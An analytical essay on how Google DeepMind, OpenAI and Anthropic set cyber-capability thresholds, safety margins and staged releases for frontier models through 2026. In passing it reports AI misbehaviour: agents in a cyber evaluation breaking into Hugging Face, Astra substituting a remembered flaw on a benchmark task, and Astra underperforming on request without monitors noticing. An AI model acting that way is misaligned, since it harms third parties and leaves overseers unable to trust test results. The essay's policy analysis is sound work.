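Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. On September 30, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". The next day, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first outside users were a select group of trusted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

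The two stages gave defenders a head start of 13 days, which is enough to scan a lot of software for flaws but much less useful for getting the repairs installed. For example, Kovacs reports Google's statement that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Fixing it within two weeks would be fast, because the supplier has to write and test a patch, and then each hospital has to find a time when it can safely update a system that staff depend on.

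A short head start can still be worthwhile if the general version has effective safeguards, because attackers then don't get the same help when the 13 days end. Defenders keep their advantage until the safeguards fail or a comparable model appears without them. The length of the head start matters much more if the safeguards are easy to get around.

Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian summary of Google's safety post, describes three layers of protection against attempts to trick the model:

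- Google's system analyses each request together with the conversation so far.
- Components inside the system look for harmful requests that appear innocent.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation if it becomes dangerous.

The second and third layers address a weakness of simple filters, which can miss an attack that a user has split into harmless-looking questions. Google's internal tests found that Argon refuses dangerous requests, including requests to write exploit code. Such tests mostly measure how the model responds to a direct request, rather than whether someone can get the same code after several days of trying. Google DeepMind's Argon report covers attempts to defeat the cyber safeguards separately, and also has sections on account enforcement, monitoring after launch and independent cyber testing.

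Vetted defenders got access without the guardrails, so the safety of that release depended on choosing the right people and protecting their accounts. The framework exempts small releases to trusted testers only if the responsible internal body finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model at the CCL. This condition is sensible because it does not rely on the model being weak. It becomes harder to meet as the programme grows. According to Punto Informatico, Google expanded access to Fairwind when it made Argon generally available.

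Google seems to have prepared its safeguards in advance. It went from announcing a model it could not clear to a general release in two weeks, which would have been difficult if it had started building the classifiers and the access programme in September. The speed does not show that the safeguards are strong enough, since a company that accepted weak ones could have moved just as fast.

### When Google told the public

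Google disclosed the first alert only in a June 2025 report, after people had already begun using a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By then, AI governance experts had criticised Google for releasing the model without documentation of its safety tests, which Fortune called an apparent violation of promises made to the US government and at international summits. The model card that followed the release was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an AI policy adviser, called its information about the safety tests "meager".

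A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was generally available. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on May 9, describes the same policy of publishing one detailed report for each model family after general release.

Google followed that policy, but the policy is flawed because attackers can misuse a public preview in much the same way as a final release. The delay also meant that defenders and governments learned late that Google thought a much more dangerous model might be only months away. Under the framework at the time, the alert was mainly for Google's own planning, but outsiders could have used the notice too.

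Google DeepMind published a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It contained much more than the card for the 2.5 preview, including the scores on both sets of cyber challenges and the decision on each CCL. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the report did not name the outside organisations that had tested the model, so readers could not judge whether they were reputable. He argued that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. Such confirmation would have been particularly useful for cyber, where Google DeepMind described the outside results as consistent with its own but gave no scores.

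Google DeepMind released the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card with the model in February 2026, but the level of detail fell again. The card reported an increase in cyber capability without giving a number. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, complained that the safety tests in general were reported without numbers. For details of the evaluations, the card referred readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier and weaker model.

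The missing number mattered more than it would have a year before. Gemini 3 Pro had solved none of the whole attacks, the kind of attack on which Google had based its last decision. If the successor to Gemini 3 Pro had solved one or two, outsiders would have learned that Gemini models had started to complete such attacks. "Still below the CCL" could be true whether the new model had solved none or several.

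Google could reasonably withhold the challenges, since publishing them would spoil the test and might help attackers. Publishing the number of challenges the model solved would carry little of that risk, and Google DeepMind had published such a count three months earlier.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to Argon on October 13, the day of the model's general release. Ordinary users could therefore read about the safeguards as soon as they had the model, which is a clear improvement on the Gemini 2.5 Pro release.

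## Cyber margins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has a formal alert threshold below its cyber CCL but has not published the level. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such threshold for cyber. OpenAI relies instead on frequent tests and forecasts, and applies safeguards before it has shown that a model needs them. Anthropic once kept a numerical buffer below the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but none of the current thresholds covers cyber.

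### OpenAI's rule of testing at every doubling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing models often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The compute interval was much smaller than the sixfold one Google DeepMind chose five months later, but OpenAI did not explain why it chose a factor of two.

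Testing at every doubling limits how much a model can grow between tests, but it does not set how far below a threshold the company should start to act. OpenAI relied on forecasting for that. It wrote that many safeguards, such as stronger security, need "adequate lead time", and it set requirements for models that had reached a level and for models it forecast would reach one. A dedicated team would report monthly to the company's leaders and board, with early warnings where needed.

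OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical example. Staff discover a much better way to prompt a model. Using the new prompts, they estimate from scaling trends that the next model will reach the Critical level for cyber within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI then stops training that model until safeguards reduce the remaining risk to High, and it strengthens security against theft.

That is in effect a six-month margin. It has an advantage over a fixed score because the forecast triggers the alert at a lower level of ability if progress speeds up. But the alert is only as reliable as the forecast, and nobody outside the company can see whether it has been triggered.

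The 2023 document also had a Medium level for cyber, which began when a model at least roughly doubled hackers' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI could release a Medium model without extra safeguards, but outsiders could see from the rating that the model had passed a threshold below High. OpenAI dropped the level in April 2025, explaining that it had not used its two lowest levels in practice.

### What changed in the 2025 framework

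The April 2025 version has no doubling rule. Its change log lists 12 changes but omits the rule's removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

A decent argument supported the change. OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models without as much training as before. If so, compute is a poor guide to when a model needs testing. The replacement covers any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the existing safeguards don't address. That standard is easy to meet, but someone has to estimate the chance before running the tests.

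OpenAI uses two kinds of tests. For automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that signal a model may have reached a capability level. "Deep dives" are slower and add other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

OpenAI's indicative threshold resembles Google's alert threshold, but it applies to the model being tested rather than the next one. Crossing it leads to safeguards or further tests, whereas Google's alert leads to a plan. The indicative threshold leaves room for measurement error, but not for capability growth between tests.

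OpenAI covers the rest without numbers. It treats any test result as a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of a model, and says it takes this uncertainty into account. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards before making a formal decision. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework includes almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look in the system cards, the safety reports that accompany each release.

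OpenAI also reworded its definition of the Critical level. The 2023 definition required a model to find and build zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which the 2025 definition changed to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new wording is easier to meet, so all of OpenAI's existing models became closer to the threshold.

### Fifty-seven days of notice

OpenAI gave the first public warning in November 2025, in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It judged that the model was below High but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On December 10, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 percent in November. The company expected upcoming models to continue this trend and was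 planning as though each new one could reach High.

The rise from 27 to 76 percent is a more than eightfold increase in the odds of success. A second rise of that size would have taken the score to about 96 percent by February, so the test was about to stop being useful when OpenAI needed it most. Some of the jump probably reflects an ability to work for longer as well as hacking skill. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to keep working after filling its context window (the amount of text it can read at once), and longer runs help on cyber tasks.

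GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December, and OpenAI again judged it very capable but below High. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber.

| Model | Released | Some published cyber results | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27% of capture-the-flag challenges | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 76% of capture-the-flag challenges, 9 of 15 cyber range scenarios | Below High |
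| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 8 of 15 range scenarios, 87% on CVE-Bench | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 12 of 15 range scenarios, 90% on CVE-Bench | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 2026 | 6 of 10 of Irregular's long scenarios | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9 of 10 of Irregular's long scenarios | Critical |

The December post gave 57 days' notice, the November card two to three months, and Google's alert 16 months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.3 in 57 days, far less than any margin in the worked example.

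The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the company did not wait for a warning to start work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the cyber safeguards as the product of a "months-long" effort, which must have begun before the December post or very soon after it. A developer that prepares safeguards in advance can use a smaller margin, closer to the worked example's factor of 3. But outsiders who also needed time to prepare, such as software makers with flaws to fix, still had only the 57 days.

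### What "treated as High" meant

OpenAI had no proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability. It applied the safeguards because the model had passed all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", which are scores on three tests that together indicate a model might have High capability.

OpenAI based its tests on a study of past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. It found that the attackers needed three skills in each attack: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. It matched each skill to a test.

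- For exploits, the model tried professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, with credit for one success in 12 attempts.
- For whole attacks, it faced 15 scenarios on simulated networks and passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials.
- For consistency, it attacked web applications from CVE-Bench without being told where the flaws were, and OpenAI averaged its success over three runs.

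OpenAI required a model to pass all three evaluations before considering it High, but passing them wasn't enough to establish that level. The capture-the-flag challenges have fixed solutions, the networks have no defenders who might interrupt an attack, and web applications are only a small part of what attackers target.

Earlier models had each missed at least one of the three thresholds. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, but the two models scored almost the same on that test, at 87 and 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, for a total of 102 runs, so the gap is about three runs. If the decision had rested on that score alone, chance could easily have put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, including the network scenarios, where the improvement was much clearer.

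In one of those scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without help. Developers can better measure a model's distance from a capability threshold by recording how much help it needs, not only whether it fails, because the help needed can shrink from one model to the next while the score stays at zero.

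GPT-5.3-Codex looked less dangerous in outside tests by Irregular. It completed none of the long scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench suite, and on shorter tasks it did no better overall than GPT-5.2, a general model that OpenAI had placed below High. For example, it solved 86 percent of the simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.2 solved all of them. The models ran in different scaffolds, so this isn't a clean comparison. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls High a "conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger.

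OpenAI was less careful in its public statements. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. By August, OpenAI was describing its previous models simply as assessed at High. It is hard to tell from these statements when, or whether, OpenAI went from treating models as High as a precaution to finding that they were High. The difference hardly matters to users, since the safeguards are the same, but it matters a great deal for measuring the margin, which is the distance between the canary scores and a model that is demonstrably at High.

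OpenAI treated the model as High but kept it open to the public. Logged-in users could use its advanced cyber abilities by default, under monitoring. People who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity, and OpenAI could send suspicious requests to a weaker model. A false alarm therefore caused most customers little inconvenience, which makes it easier to act early.

### From High to Critical in six months

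OpenAI announced its "cannot rule out" finding for Astra on August 7, 2026, six months and two days after that release. The test results were only days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. Few companies disclose such findings that quickly. The timing also meant that the warning arrived at the same time as the model.

GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's long scenarios in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than half of them at least once. An alert set at, for example, the first scenario completed by any model would have given earlier notice, no later than GPT-5.6 Sol, a generation before Critical. Nobody knew in February which test would track the threshold. Still, the framework has only two levels, High and Critical, with no formal threshold between them.

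OpenAI had also not finished defining its response to a Critical model. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has specified the necessary safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. ailabwatch pointed out in 2025 that the framework lacked these specifications, and it still lacked them when Astra arrived.

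OpenAI's partial pause on Astra arguably followed the rule, since the company specified new controls and stopped whatever fell short of them. But the halt is meant to keep a company from having to devise the standard when it already has the model. A margin below Critical should have given OpenAI time to write the standard beforehand.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28. It released Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the Critical finding and 27 days after the first announcement.

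### How strong the Critical finding is

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes experiments on two targets in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In both cases it found previously unknown flaws.

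The automated tests are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which models must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from the following year and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

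In Irregular's tests, Astra broke into real browsers, phones and cloud databases through unknown flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires exploits in "many hardened" systems, and OpenAI's experts showed exploits in two. It was reasonable and cautious to conclude from those two, plus Irregular's less hardened targets, that Astra could do the same to many others. A stricter reader could have left Astra at "cannot rule out", and OpenAI would still have had to treat it the same way.

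GPT-6 Astra is a released model at the top of OpenAI's scale. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with access for defenders to widen later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It has also retired two of the three tests behind the High decision because newer models solve nearly all the tasks in them. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardest range in well under half the time GPT-6 Astra took. OpenAI's framework has no higher level for GPT-6.2 Astra or any stronger model to approach.

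### Anthropic's buffer and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic started from a clearer number, a sixfold buffer, which it dropped in October 2024. At the same time, it adopted a fourfold testing interval, which would have used up most of the buffer had it stayed. The remaining factor of 1.5 would have had to cover later elicitation and measurement error, for which the worked example uses a factor of 3.

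None of this applied to hacking. Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed cyber operations as an ability the company would investigate, but set no threshold for them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards that threshold required. It also ran capture-the-flag challenges on the model, but because there was no cyber threshold, no score would have triggered safeguards in the same way.

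One argument against setting a cyber threshold is that restricting every model above a certain score would also hold back defenders. But without a threshold, Anthropic could not make a "cannot rule out" finding for cyber, and nobody could say whether Opus 4's margin was wide or narrow. The capability tiers in Anthropic's newer Frontier Compliance Framework may fill part of this gap.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the access decision

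Anthropic's policy lacked a measure of cyber capability, but AISI provided one with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Claude Opus 4.6, which came two months earlier, had completed half the steps on average.

If effective compute grew sixfold a year, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.35 between the two releases, and a sixfold buffer could cover several such increases. The old buffer might still have failed, because Mythos Preview may have used far more compute than that growth rate implies, and a small gain in skill can turn many nearly complete attacks into complete ones.

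Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before another developer released a comparable model. Anthropic expected that to take six to 18 months, but it took less than one month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos, and had done better than Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

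Ten attempts per model are too few to tell the two models apart, and the models could still differ in abilities these tests don't measure, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. But on the available evidence the estimate was far off, even though it came from the people who knew the model best. A margin that depends on forecasting rivals' progress deserves less trust than one that depends on a company's own training plans.

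The episode also shows how much an access decision depends on the company making it. Anthropic and OpenAI had models with similar results on the same government test in the same month. Anthropic kept its model to a limited group, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 under the safeguards it had been building since February. Both choices are defensible, but Anthropic had no published rule requiring the stricter one.

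The two companies' later releases look more alike. Anthropic split one model into Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra and Daybreak Blue. The important distinction is then between groups of users rather than between models, and a developer can make it without knowing exactly how capable the model is. The safeguards on the general version have to work, because the company no longer claims the model is too weak to be dangerous.

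### Capability before release

Both companies' rules focus on release, but two events in 2026 showed how much can happen before it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, Astra, the first model it placed at Critical, was not involved, so the agents must have run on models that it had placed lower or had not yet classified.

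In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its released models would probably have prevented the break-in. This is some reassurance about customers' use of the models but very little about testing, because testers often switch those safeguards off to see what a model can do. A developer therefore needs secure test environments before it runs the tests that would show whether a model is dangerous. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its test environments.

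On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not say how those models compare with any threshold, but the statement is good evidence that the companies' strongest internal models can do things nobody has reported from the public ones. Outsiders who estimate a margin from released models will therefore tend to overestimate it.

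### Judgement or numbers fixed in advance

Neither company has published reasons for the size of a cyber margin. OpenAI never explained its factor of two, and it describes the canary thresholds without justifying where it set them. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was giving up a precise buffer because the science could not support one. That reason does not explain how the company would notice that its informal estimate had become too small.

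The case for judgement is partly that tests quickly become outdated. If OpenAI had fixed a score in April 2025, it would have referred to tests the company retired 17 months later. Scores can also mislead in ways that an expert might catch, as when Astra answered one ExploitBench task from memory. Developers also cannot assume that a model is trying to do well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform in a test, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Judgement has erred on the side of caution at least twice, with GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos Preview.

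Critics can accept all of this and still object that a company can relax a judgement without anyone seeing it. ailabwatch concluded that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves both the tests and the required strength of the safeguards so open. Readers could notice when the doubling rule disappeared, even though the change log didn't mention it, because the rule set a specific number. If OpenAI had promised only to test "often enough", readers would have had no way to spot a similar change. Both companies could also still offer customers a useful product when they made their cautious decisions. A number fixed in advance matters most when caution would require a company to give up much more.

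OpenAI's work on biology suggests that the two approaches can be combined. To judge whether a model is approaching Critical in this area, OpenAI uses a test in which the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble properly. The Astra system card gives a provisional threshold of 0.600, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and reports scores of 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.528 for Astra. For three newer tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts before choosing thresholds. It says that setting them was difficult and that it expects to change them.

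This shows roughly how far the models are from the threshold, and that they did not get closer from one generation to the next. The experts still decide what the scores mean. OpenAI also retired two older biology tests and published their thresholds, the models' final scores and its reasons for retiring them. In one of the tests, a label in the test environment had revealed how many of the answers were correct. In the cyber section of the same document, OpenAI reports many scores but does not state in the text what score on any of those tests would have indicated Critical.
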